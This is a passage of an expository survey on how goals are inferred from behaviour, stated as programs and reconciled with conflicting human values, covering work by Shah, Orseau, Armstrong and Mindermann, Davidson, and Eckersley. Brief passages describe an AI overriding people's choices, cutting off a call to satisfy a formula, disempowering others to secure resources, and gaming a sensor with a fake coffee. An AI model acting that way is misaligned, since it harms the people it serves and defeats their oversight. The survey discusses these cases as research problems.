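One remedy is to stop rewards from depending on actions. Suppose a robot paces between squares A and B, although it could stay on either, and the reward may depend only on the square. If one square has a higher reward, staying there is better than pacing, and if the rewards are equal, pacing and staying tie. No reward of this kind makes pacing the single best choice, so the restriction rules out some goals, including some that people have. For example, the owner of a patrol robot wants it to pace.

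Another proposal counts only goals that describe the behaviour more briefly than a table of the robot's moves would. If the robot has four possible moves, the table takes two bits per square, or 200 bits for an office with 100 squares and 20,000 bits for one with 10,000. The reward R contains the whole table, so it saves nothing. "Take the shortest route to the coffee machine", together with a program that finds routes, is the same length for an office of any size. The table may still be shorter for a small office, but the goal is much shorter for a large one.

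A short description of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to show that the agent has a goal. "Always go left" is a very short description of how a robot behaves, but few people would call it a goal. Someone who wanted to keep going left would clear obstacles out of the way, while this robot just bumps into walls.

Shah himself suggests, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, that a goal should predict what an agent does in new situations. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One looks ahead through all the possible moves and replies, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play the normal game identically. If we change the rules so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Assuming that a program is trying to win therefore predicts the first program's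 behaviour under both sets of rules, but the second program's only under the normal rules.

This is close to what people mean when they worry about a machine's goals, because they want to know what it will do when something changes. But the test needs a list of changes, because a larger table that covered both versions of the game would pass for this change and could still fail for the next. Shah also needs to exclude goals such as "follow this particular policy", and he admits that he has no theory of which goals to exclude.

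### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the question into a contest between two explanations. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" is described by what it tries to achieve. If both explanations start with a probability of one half, Bayes' rule gives

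P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over a set of possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over a set of possible mechanical rules.

A thermostat is on the borderline between a device and an agent, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A neural network trained to play Go may be purely reactive, but a mechanical description would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is far shorter.

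Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move from the object's last move and whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Each agent's goal is to reach one balloon, and it makes mistakes at some constant rate. The factors in the table follow from the probabilities they report.

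| Movement | Better explanation | How many times better |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 940 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | about 98,000 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | agent that can change its goal | about 700 trillion |
| At random for 100 steps | device | about 12 |

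The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence for a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the clumsy trip is longer and the blue balloon is hard to reach by accident. In the fourth row, the device explanation would be favoured by a factor of about a trillion if agents couldn't change their goals.

The method only compares the explanations it is given. For the random object, giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step would have predicted the movement about 20 times better than either explanation, so "device" was only the better of two poor explanations. An object that followed the walls also counted as a device, but "avoid walls" wasn't among the possible goals. Orseau and colleagues accept that the resulting probability depends on the observer and call it subjective.

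### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than pure chance does. They don't assume that the agent is good at pursuing the goal. For each level of success, they take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice, this policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The score is

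the highest value, over all β, of the average of log P(action taken) − log(1 / number of actions).

A robot at a junction sees a sign showing which way the coffee machine is, and each direction comes up half the time. This example is adapted from the paper's mouse, which can smell whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right. If the robot goes towards the coffee 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy also does so 80% of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the robot's actions is −0.50. Pure chance gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A robot that always goes towards the coffee scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

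We can apply a small version of the comparison between agents and devices to the same robot. Suppose we watch ten choices, five with the coffee on each side. Under the device explanation, the robot has a separate unknown rate of going left for each sign. Under the agent explanation, it wants either to reach the coffee or to avoid it, and has a single unknown error rate. We assume that each unknown rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the robot always goes towards the coffee, the device explanation gives this behaviour a probability of 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, and the agent explanation gives it 1/11. The agent explanation gives the higher probability because it has one unknown rate to fit instead of two.

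| The robot's choices | Score for coffee | Agent or device? |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the coffee | 0.69 | agent, 3.3 to 1 |
| Towards it four times out of five on each side | 0.19 | agent, 1.8 to 1 |
| Always left | 0 | device, 77 to 1 |
| Always away from the coffee | 0.69 | agent, 3.3 to 1 |

Both methods give sensible results for the robot that always goes left, which would have passed a test of brevity alone. But neither can distinguish the robot that seeks coffee from the one that avoids it unless we assume that the robot is competent. A robot that always goes away from the coffee might dislike coffee, or it might love coffee and misread every sign. MacDermott and colleagues deliberately give seeking and avoiding the same score, because either pattern is unlikely to be an accident, and they note that one could give the avoider a negative score instead.

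The score also depends on which variables the utility function is defined over. If we allowed utility functions over the robot's own moves, the robot that always goes left would get the maximum score, as would any other deterministic robot. This is the triviality result again. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals over other variables, such as the state of the environment. For the same reason, they say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little.

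A goal inferred from behaviour can be narrower than the agent's real goal. In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with a cliff, wind and a target area of one to four squares. As the target area grew, a perfect agent's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger target takes less skill. When the method had to infer the goal from behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

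A goal for which the agent scores highly can also be an instrumental one. If the agent's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the agent scores at least as high for tomorrow's outcome as for next week's. We then can't tell from its behaviour which outcome it wants for its own sake. The score also covers only the situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changed environments might separate true goals from accidental ones, as in Shah's test, but they leave this to future work.

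### Inferring the goal itself

If we are confident that an agent has a goal, we can try to infer it using inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed in a 2000 paper. Given an environment and the agent's behaviour, we look for a reward function that explains the behaviour. In the simplest version, we assume the agent acts optimally, so the action it takes in each state must be worth at least as much as every other action. This gives a set of inequalities that the rewards must satisfy.

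These inequalities always have more than one solution. A reward of 0 for everything satisfies them all, because every policy is then optimal. Early methods therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Later methods mostly assume "noisy rationality", in which a person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the office robot's owner goes to one coffee machine 73% of the time and to another 27% of the time, this assumption implies that the first is worth about 1 unit more to her.

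Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, like changes of scale that leave every comparison between policies the same, but the rest can matter. Someone who walks straight from the coffee machine to her desk may want to get there quickly or to walk past the window. An observer can find out which by rearranging the office and watching her again. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that enough of these experiments can in principle identify the reward function, apart from harmless changes.

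Their result needs strong assumptions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list them: the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally, adapts perfectly to each new environment, and is available for any experiment the observer designs. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models, and people don't satisfy them either.

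Noisy rationality allows for mistakes, but it assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. People also make the same mistake again and again. If the owner wants to eat less sugar but takes a biscuit nine times out of ten when she passes the tin, the method infers that she wants biscuits. Researchers have built versions that infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, along with the preferences, but someone has to specify which biases to look for.

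### When the agent may be irrational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we assume nothing about how rational a person is. They describe the person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and bad habits. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to work out both p and R from it.

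Without further assumptions, an agent's goal can't be inferred from its behaviour. Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce that policy regardless. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that "she wants coffee and is fairly sensible" need not be simpler than a planner that has all of her behaviour written into it.

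Their appendix has an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he could have, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call his bet or fold, and she calls. Here are three extreme readings of her action:

| Reading | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
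|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | calling is worth 1, folding 0 | she takes the best action |
| Fully anti-rational | calling is worth −1, folding 0 | she takes the worst action |
| No goal | both are worth 0 | she calls whatever she wants |

We can extend each reading to everything Alice ever does. In the rational reading, whatever she does is worth 1 and everything else 0, which is the triviality result in a slightly different form. In the anti-rational reading, the rewards are reversed and she picks the lowest. In the last reading, the planner contains her whole policy.

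If a planner and reward function fit Alice, applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. Each of the three extreme readings needs only that description and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 for this action and 0 for the others". These readings are therefore among the shortest explanations in any reasonable programming language.

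A similar argument applies to more sensible explanations. If "Alice wants money and plays well" fits her behaviour, so does "Alice wants to lose money and always does the opposite of what would achieve her goal". The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to decide which is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the extreme ones. It has to specify which of Alice's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and her policy doesn't contain this information. For example, irrelevant numbers that people have just seen affect how much they will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as with Allais's lotteries. If the sensible explanation is just 20 bits longer than an extreme one, weighting by description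 length makes the extreme one about a million times as likely.

This last part is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for simple machines than for people. If the office robot does plan its route from a formula, the shortest description of its behaviour is probably the planner plus the formula. The sensible explanation is then about as short as the extreme ones, but no shorter. The opposite explanation, that the robot hates coffee and always fails to avoid it, is about as short too.

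People who hear this result often try to repair the measure of simplicity. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the reading without a goal takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three extreme readings, but other bad explanations would remain, such as ones that use a different extreme reading for each half of Alice's life. Someone could also choose a language in which the sensible explanation is short, but they would first have to know which explanation is right.

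### Assumptions that would decide

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which no observation can supply. Modest ones might be enough. If we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by acting at random, we can rule out the anti-rational reading. If we assume that they care about results such as money or company, and not about each action for its own sake, we can also rule out the reading in which everything Alice does is worth 1. Her regrets could be evidence of mistakes if we also assume that people are usually right when they call something a mistake.

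Even then, one action can have two sensible explanations. Perhaps Alice wants money and trusts the odds, which make it almost certain that Bob has the weaker hand. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, believes from his confidence that he has the tens, and calls so that he can win a large pot and feel good about it. Both goals lead her to call, although they are exact opposites in this hand.

Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help, if we assume she is reasonably rational and wants the same thing in both games. Examining her brain might also help. If her decision process estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want money. If the process instead estimates that chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. But we would still have to establish that a given pattern in her brain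 represents her chance of winning.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. Developers could try to build the same assumptions into machines. The theorem rules out learning goals from behaviour and simplicity alone, but a machine might still learn them from behaviour and a few well-chosen assumptions.

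Overestimating or underestimating how rational people are can do harm. A program that treats every purchase as a sign of what people want will infer that a manipulative advert served customers well. A program that assumes people make many mistakes has a reason to take decisions away from them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a machine given an imperfectly rational person's true reward function can always increase that reward by overriding the person's choices, because the model doesn't yet give any weight to people's right to decide for themselves.

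### Tests on language models

Researchers who test language models can avoid some of these problems by stating the goal in the model's instructions. They then only have to work out how far the model's behaviour is directed at that goal. A success rate doesn't measure this alone, because a model whose behaviour is directed at the goal may still lack the ability to achieve it.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate a model's goal-directedness from its abilities. They define goal-directedness as the model's willingness to use its abilities, which they estimate by testing it on parts of the task. The full tasks involve gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. For example, a model might take accurate measurements when asked to do only that, but take a single careless one when it needs the measurement for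 a larger task. It would score lower than an equally skilled model that measured several times. According to Arghal and colleagues, the results show that goal-directedness differs measurably from performance and carries over from one task to another.

Arghal and colleagues also examined the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that is open to researchers. They had it move through grids to a target square, showing it the whole grid as text and letting it choose one move at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, the model made ten attempts at each of ten grids. A program worked out the best moves for comparison.

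The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Every move was optimal on grids without inner walls, but only two-thirds were in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made little difference to how well the model did, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts.

Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two equally short routes led to the target, and one passed the key. The model picked up the key in 67% of attempts. It reached the target in 71% of all attempts, compared with 76% on the same grid without a key. With 100 pairs of attempts,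 that difference could easily be due to chance.

The model may have detoured to the key because getting it was part of its goal, or because the key distracted it. Arghal and colleagues suspect distraction, because keys usually mean progress in the games described in models' training data. But the behaviour also fits the goal "reach the target, and get keys if it isn't too much trouble". Calling the detours mistakes assumes that the instructions state the model's whole goal.

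To find out whether wrong moves came from wrong beliefs, the researchers trained a "probe", a small separate network that predicts what the model represents from its internal activity. Using activity recorded before the model started reasoning about its move, the probe correctly labelled about 70% to 75% of the squares as wall, open floor, target and so on. On average, it placed both the model and the target less than two squares from their true positions. After the model had reasoned, the map was harder to decode, but another probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, up from 42% before the reasoning.

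The researchers then worked out the best moves on this blurred map. On average across conditions, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. If the map shows what the model believed, many of its apparent failures were sensible attempts to reach a target whose location it had slightly wrong.

Some of that 58% must be luck, because one or two of the four possible moves are usually right on any map. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map, so the real grid explained them better. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the target, the map explained the moves better than the real grid, but this change also made more moves count as right.

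They also tried changing the model's internal activity to make it act as if it or the target were somewhere else. This affected its moves only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model may therefore hold the map without using it, at least in that form, to choose its moves.

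## Translating goals that people state into programs

We can ask people what they want instead of inferring their goals from their behaviour. They answer in ordinary language, so someone has to translate the answers into a goal language. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, did this for 98 goals that people had invented. Their results give some idea of where human goals lie among all the programs a goal language allows.

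### Games in a simulated bedroom

The researchers recruited people online and let them explore a simulated child's bedroom containing balls, blocks, a bin and other objects. Each person had to invent a one-player game that used only what was in the room and had a scoring rule. They described the game in English, had a chance to play it, and could then revise it. We can turn almost any goal into a game by awarding points for achieving it.

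The researchers translated the games by hand. They began with PDDL and changed the language whenever a game contained something PDDL could not express clearly. Each program contains "preferences", which describe the play, and a scoring rule. It may also specify how to prepare the room and when the game ends.

In one participant's game, the player throws a ball so that it touches a wall, then catches or touches it, and scores a point each time this works. Written out from this description in the researchers' language, the main parts look roughly like this:

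```
(:constraints
  (preference wallBounce
    (exists (?b - ball ?w - wall)
      (then
        (once (agent_holds ?b))
        (hold-while
          (and (not (agent_holds ?b)) (in_motion ?b))
          (touch ?w ?b))
        (once (or (agent_holds ?b) (touch agent ?b)))))))
(:scoring (count wallBounce))
```

The operator *once* describes a single moment. *Hold-while* describes a stretch of time in which one condition is true throughout and another is true at some point. So the player must hold the ball, the ball must then move freely and touch a wall on the way, and the player must then hold or touch it again. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine, much like a reward machine, and runs it on a recording of someone's play. If the ball comes to rest before the player reaches it, the middle condition fails and the throw scores nothing.

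To see what the games had in common, the researchers broke the programs into pieces such as "the player holds some object", ignoring which object. They found 126 different pieces. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, and three of those five are enough to describe throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the pieces appeared only once. In one unusual game, for example, players had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. People also relied on their knowledge of how objects behave, proposing games that involved throwing balls and stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

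The language suits these games partly because the researchers revised it while translating them. They also left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. The 98 translations therefore show that programs can express a wide range of playful goals, but not that they can express every goal people come up with.

### Well-formed and faithful translations

A translation can be well formed but unfaithful, meaning that it evaluates histories differently than the person who stated the goal would. The program above is well formed, but the language has no word for throwing, so the program describes a thrown ball as one that is moving while nobody holds it. That is also true of a rolling ball. A player could score a point by rolling the ball gently against the wall and picking it up before it stops, which the inventor of the game may not have wanted.

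The supplement to the paper's preprint, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), checks the programs against 382 recordings of participants in the room. The 98 programs have 249 components (preferences and conditions for preparing the room). Of these, 226 were satisfied by at least one participant. Of the other 23, 11 were achievable but very hard, and the interpreter couldn't yet recognise 12. The researchers had also asked people to try their own games, and of the 98 inventors, 86 satisfied at least one component of their own program and 56 satisfied every component.

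These figures are hard to interpret, because someone who didn't satisfy their own program may have missed the bin. The check is also better at finding programs that are too strict than ones that are too lenient. If a translation wrongly counts rolling as throwing, the goal's inventor will satisfy it more easily. To find such errors, the researchers could have shown people recordings that the program accepts and asked whether each should count.

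### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues also built a program that generates new games. It needs a measure of how human-like a game is, and it uses a weighted sum of 89 features:

f(g) = θ₁φ₁(g) + θ₂φ₂(g) + … + θ₈₉φ₈₉(g).

Each feature φ is a number between 0 and 1 that a computer can work out from the game's program g. One feature records whether the program uses every variable it defines, for example, and another gives the share of its conditions that some participant had satisfied while playing. The weights θ come from comparing real games with corrupted ones. To corrupt a game, the researchers deleted a random part of its program and filled the gap with random code that the grammar allows. They made 1,024 corrupted versions of each game, then adjusted the weights to reduce the quantity

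−log( exp f(real) / (exp f(real) + the sum of exp f(corrupted)) ).

With a single corrupted version, the loss is 0.69 if both games have the same score, but 0.13 if the real game scores 2 points higher. Training therefore shifts the weights towards whatever distinguishes real games from corrupted ones.

The generator keeps an archive of games so that it doesn't just produce versions of throwing a ball into a bin, as it would if it searched only for the highest score. The archive has 2,000 cells, each for a different kind of game, such as one with two throwing preferences and no preparation. At each step, the generator picks a game from the archive and changes it at random, sometimes by swapping parts with another game. The new version enters the cell for its kind if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring game. The search starts from random programs, not human games, and evaluates about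 six million candidates.

The search filled all 2,000 cells, and 1,889 of the resulting games scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game. The scores also seem to generalise beyond the games used to set the weights. When Davidson and colleagues set the weights using only 78 of the human games, the other 20 scored just as well on average.

Random sampling did far worse. The researchers drew 6,144,000 programs from the grammar, choosing each rule about as often as the human games used it. These programs filled only 251 cells. Only 11 of the programs, fewer than two in a million, passed a check for basic coherence that every human game passes.

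This number counts programs, and different programs can state the same goal. The check rejects redundant code such as "not not holding the ball", even though it means the same as "holding the ball", so some of the rejected programs must state sensible goals in a clumsy way. The grammar also allows goals that are physically impossible. When the researchers removed the features based on what participants had managed to do in the room, the share of generated games whose components had each been satisfied by someone fell from 76% to 29%. Finding goals that people might want takes knowledge of the world as well as a grammar that can express them.

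### How human the generated games seemed

The researchers then asked 100 new people to rate games without knowing where they came from, and collected 892 evaluations. They compared 30 human games, 30 generated games from the same cells as those human games, and 30 generated games from cells that contained no human game. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 5, include:

| Question | Human games | Generated, same cells | Generated, other cells |
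|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Raters didn't reliably distinguish the human games from the generated ones in the same cells. The generated games weren't copies of the human ones. The two games in a pair shared more than half of their relevant play recordings in only seven of the 30 pairs.

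The generated games from other cells seemed clearly less human, by 0.69 points out of five. The paper gives this difference as 1.40, but that number is on a statistical model's own continuous scale. The true difference may be larger than the ratings show, because the researchers excluded ten generated games that scored much lower than the rest.

Some of the less human-like games combine sensible parts in strange ways. One gives 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs in the bin, plus a point for every throw. Another has the player throw golf balls into a bin and subtracts four points for each one that lands there.

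The raters agreed little with each other, reaching 0.15 for human-likeness and at most 0.23 for any question on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. With ratings this noisy, a test can easily miss a moderate difference. When the researchers adjusted for the games' fitness scores, the human games scored 0.61 higher on the model's scale than the generated games in the same cells, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Even for the human games, the raters read descriptions that GPT-4 had written from the programs, which may be why those games scored below 3 ("moderately human-like").

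The 98 human games occupy 47 of the 2,000 cells, but this is weak evidence that human goals fill about 2% of the space. The games could fill at most 98 cells, and at least 70% of the empty cells are for games with four preferences, because four preferences allow more combinations. The ratings are better evidence that human goals are concentrated in certain regions, since generated games become less human-like outside the cells that people used, even when they follow the grammar and score well. The boundaries of these regions remain unclear because another group of people in another room would invent other games.

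### Translation by language models

Translating by hand is practical for 98 games, but not for a robot that receives requests all day. Davidson and colleagues suggest that language models could do the translating, and cite earlier systems in which a model writes reward functions as code. A parser can immediately check whether such a translation is well formed, but it can't check whether the program matches the goal the person stated.

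The descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for the raters illustrate the difference. In one of the preprint's examples, a simple rule-based program produced a stilted but accurate sentence with the condition that a flat block "is used in the setup", meaning the preparation of the room. GPT-4 changed this to a flat block "used in the setup of a building". The new sentence reads better but states a different condition. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

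Other errors come from words that have slightly different meanings in English and in logic. Suppose Ann tells the office robot, "Don't knock until my call is over." An obvious translation into LTL is

*(not knock) until (call over)*.

In LTL, this is true only if the call ends at some point. If Ann talks for the rest of the day, a robot that never knocks still violates the formula. A robot that could cut off the phone would have a reason to do so. Logicians therefore also use a "weak until", which does not require the second condition to ever become true. We can express it by adding *or always (not knock)* to the formula. Both versions are well formed, and they give the same result for every call that ends.

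One way to catch such errors is to have a model write several translations and look for histories that satisfy some of them but not others. For LTL, a program can find these histories automatically by comparing the formulas' automata. Here it would find one in which the call never ends and the robot never knocks. The program could describe this history in English, and Ann could say whether the robot did what she wanted without reading any logic. But the method only reveals differences between the translations, so it won't catch the omission if they all leave out the vase on Ann's desk.

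### Goals that are harder to translate

The bedroom games had clear rules, and the researchers excluded games that needed too much interpretation. Many everyday goals are vaguer. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. They suggest translating it into a probability distribution over several programs.

Suppose a student takes three subjects with a pass mark of 50. She can concentrate on two of them and get 95, 95 and 45, or divide her time evenly and get 75 in each. We might give a probability of 50% to the program "get the highest average", 30% to "pass every subject" and 20% to "get at least 90 in something". Concentrating on two subjects is better under the first program, because her average is 78 rather than 75, and under the third, because she gets 95 in two subjects. It is worse under the second, because she fails one. It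 therefore has a 70% chance of being the better plan.

A probability distribution over the programs reflects our uncertainty better than picking one program does, but it leaves out how much each result matters. Failing a subject might be a disaster under one reading, while a three-point change in the average might hardly matter under another. To account for this, we would have to put the programs' scores on a common scale, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide. The distribution also covers only the readings that someone thought of. If doing well in school includes making friends, none of the three programs is right.

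The same sentence can also mean different things to different people. "Leave the kitchen tidy" might mean empty worktops to Ann and clean dishes on the rack to Ben. Davidson and colleagues note that such cases may break the assumption that each stated goal corresponds to one program, and again suggest using a distribution over programs. That distribution can represent a robot's uncertainty about what Ann means, in which case the robot can ask her. It can also represent a difference between what Ann and Ben mean when both have asked for a tidy kitchen. Then there may be no single intended meaning to discover, and they have to agree on one.

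Goals about other people are also hard to translate because they can depend on what those people believe. The conditions in the bedroom language concern physical facts, such as whether a ball is moving or a block is on the desk. Davidson and colleagues expect their approach to extend, with changes to the language, to games for several players, such as tag. Tag is mostly about who touches whom, but someone who wants to let a child win without the child noticing has a goal that depends on what the child believes. We could add a condition called "child believes the game was fair" and write a well-formed program with it, but the program would be useful only if something could detect when that condition is true.

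### Values that don't form a single ranking

All these translations assume that people have some definite goal, even if it is hard to put into words. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people instead construct their preferences from reasons and values, often only when they have to choose, and may have no common scale for weighing one value against another. If so, no single utility function represents what a person values, and no list of utility functions, however long, will contain one that does.

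Part of this objection is an argument for different goal languages. Tan and colleagues include temporal logic, reward machines and partial orders among the alternatives to simple rewards. A partial order is a ranking that can leave some pairs uncompared. Suppose one job pays 60,000 and leaves 20 free hours a week, while another pays 50,000 and leaves 30. A program could return both numbers for each job and rank one job above another only if it is at least as good in both respects and better in one. It would leave these two jobs uncompared, even if the first paid 61,000.

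By itself, this rule is too weak even to rank a job that pays a million and leaves 29 free hours above the one that pays 50 and leaves 30. The person could add that a free hour is worth between 0.5 and 2 in pay. The job that pays a million then ranks higher at any rate in that range. The two original jobs still can't be ranked, because the better-paid one pays 10 more but leaves 10 fewer free hours, which are worth between 5 and 20. A list of goals can include incomplete values like these if it includes partial orders as well as complete rankings.

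### Principles that conflict

Some conflicts can't be resolved by any ranking, however complicated. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on results from population ethics, which asks how to compare populations of different sizes and levels of welfare. He has in mind systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as those that help to allocate doctors' time. One of the results, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, concerns four principles that many people find hard to reject. We can illustrate it with four populations:

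- P has 100 people with a welfare of 90.
- Q has 100 people with a welfare of 91, and a million with a welfare of 1.
- R has 1,000,100 people with a welfare of 2.
- S has 1,000,100 people with a welfare of 3.

The four principles compare them as follows:

| Principle | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make a population worse | Q is at least as good as P |
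| If enough people are at the bottom of an unequal population, an equal one of the same size is at least as good, even if its welfare is only slightly above the bottom level | R is at least as good as Q |
| If two equal populations have the same size, the one with higher welfare is better | S is better than R |
| Some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living | P is at least as good as S |

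(If a million people aren't enough for the second comparison, we can use a larger number.) The first three comparisons imply that S is better than P, which contradicts the last. No complete and transitive ranking satisfies all four principles.

Learning the ranking from people wouldn't solve the problem. If people accept the principles, their comparisons of pairs of populations will form a cycle, so any complete ranking a machine learns from them must contradict some of those comparisons. Some philosophers choose a principle to give up, for instance by accepting that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it.

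Although an office robot will never have to compare these populations, Eckersley argues that the same tensions already affect smaller decisions by bureaucracies and the software that supports them, and that similar conflicts are likely between other values, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. This is plausible, but a conflict between two values doesn't by itself produce an impossibility theorem. In the jobs example, pay conflicts with free time, and people can often settle such conflicts by deciding how much pay they would give up for more free time.

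### Leaving the conflict open

Eckersley proposes making the machine's goal uncertain. If the machine uses a partial order, it must leave at least two of the four comparisons open. If it left open only the one between P and S, the other three would settle it by implying that S is better than P.

A partial order doesn't determine what a machine should do when it can't compare its options. Eckersley mentions doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for an option that is clearly better. None is ideal. Doing nothing, for example, also has consequences, and in a hospital it may be the worst choice.

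The alternative is a probability distribution over complete rankings. Eckersley proves that if n principles form a circle, at least one of them must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. The reason is simple if we leave ties aside. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and they can't all be below 1/n. For the four populations, the best we can do is to give a probability of 25% to each of these rankings, from best to worst:

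- S, R, Q, P
- R, Q, P, S
- Q, P, S, R
- P, S, R, Q

Each ranking violates one principle, so each principle has a 75% chance of being satisfied.

Suppose a machine with such a distribution chooses between two populations at a time and always takes the one more likely to be better. It will go from P to Q, from Q to R, from R to S, and from S back to P, each time with 75% confidence. It could therefore be vulnerable to a money pump even though its probabilities are consistent. As a safer rule, Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be the best of all those available if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. With all four populations available, each has a 25% chance of being the best, so the machine would ask. Averaging the rankings' utilities instead would produce a single complete ranking again, which would violate one of the principles.

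Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines would be safer if they were uncertain about their goals. He expects that machines certain of their open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either claim. One reason for doubt is that money and computers would be useful for nearly every goal an uncertain machine considers possible, so it could still have a reason to take them from people.

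### Goals limited to a role

Tan and colleagues propose a more radical change. They think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected should help negotiate these standards. Nobody would then need to find a single expression for all of a person's values, let alone humanity's. Different systems could have different goals, each covering a limited range of situations.

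For the office robot, the standards might be to serve people in the order they ask, stay out of rooms with closed doors and keep private conversations private. We could write the rule about doors in LTL, and a reward machine could track a queue of limited length. Ann and Ben can accept these rules even if they disagree about politics or the value of art, because the robot's work hardly depends on these questions. Tan and colleagues also consider it reasonable to learn rewards from people in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against each other. The bedroom games are a good example, since each inventor chose how many points everything was worth.

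A role makes the translation shorter, but some of the earlier difficulties return in borderline and unforeseen cases. "Keep private conversations private" requires the robot to recognise what is private, and Ann and Ben may disagree about that. If a fire breaks out, the robot should presumably ignore the queue and open the closed doors to warn people, even though nobody wrote a rule for this. We could add a rule for fires and another for floods, or tell the robot to do what a good assistant would do. The last instruction covers every case, but it is about as hard to translate as "do well in school".

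## Making a formal goal refer to the world and to human values

The office robot's formula, *eventually (coffee delivered) and always not (vase broken)*, is exact only if something determines when "coffee delivered" is true. In a small office, the designer can supply a sensor that reports "coffee" when a full cup arrives. But the formula doesn't tie the symbol to coffee rather than to the sensor's report, so a robot could satisfy it by delivering a cup of warm brown water.

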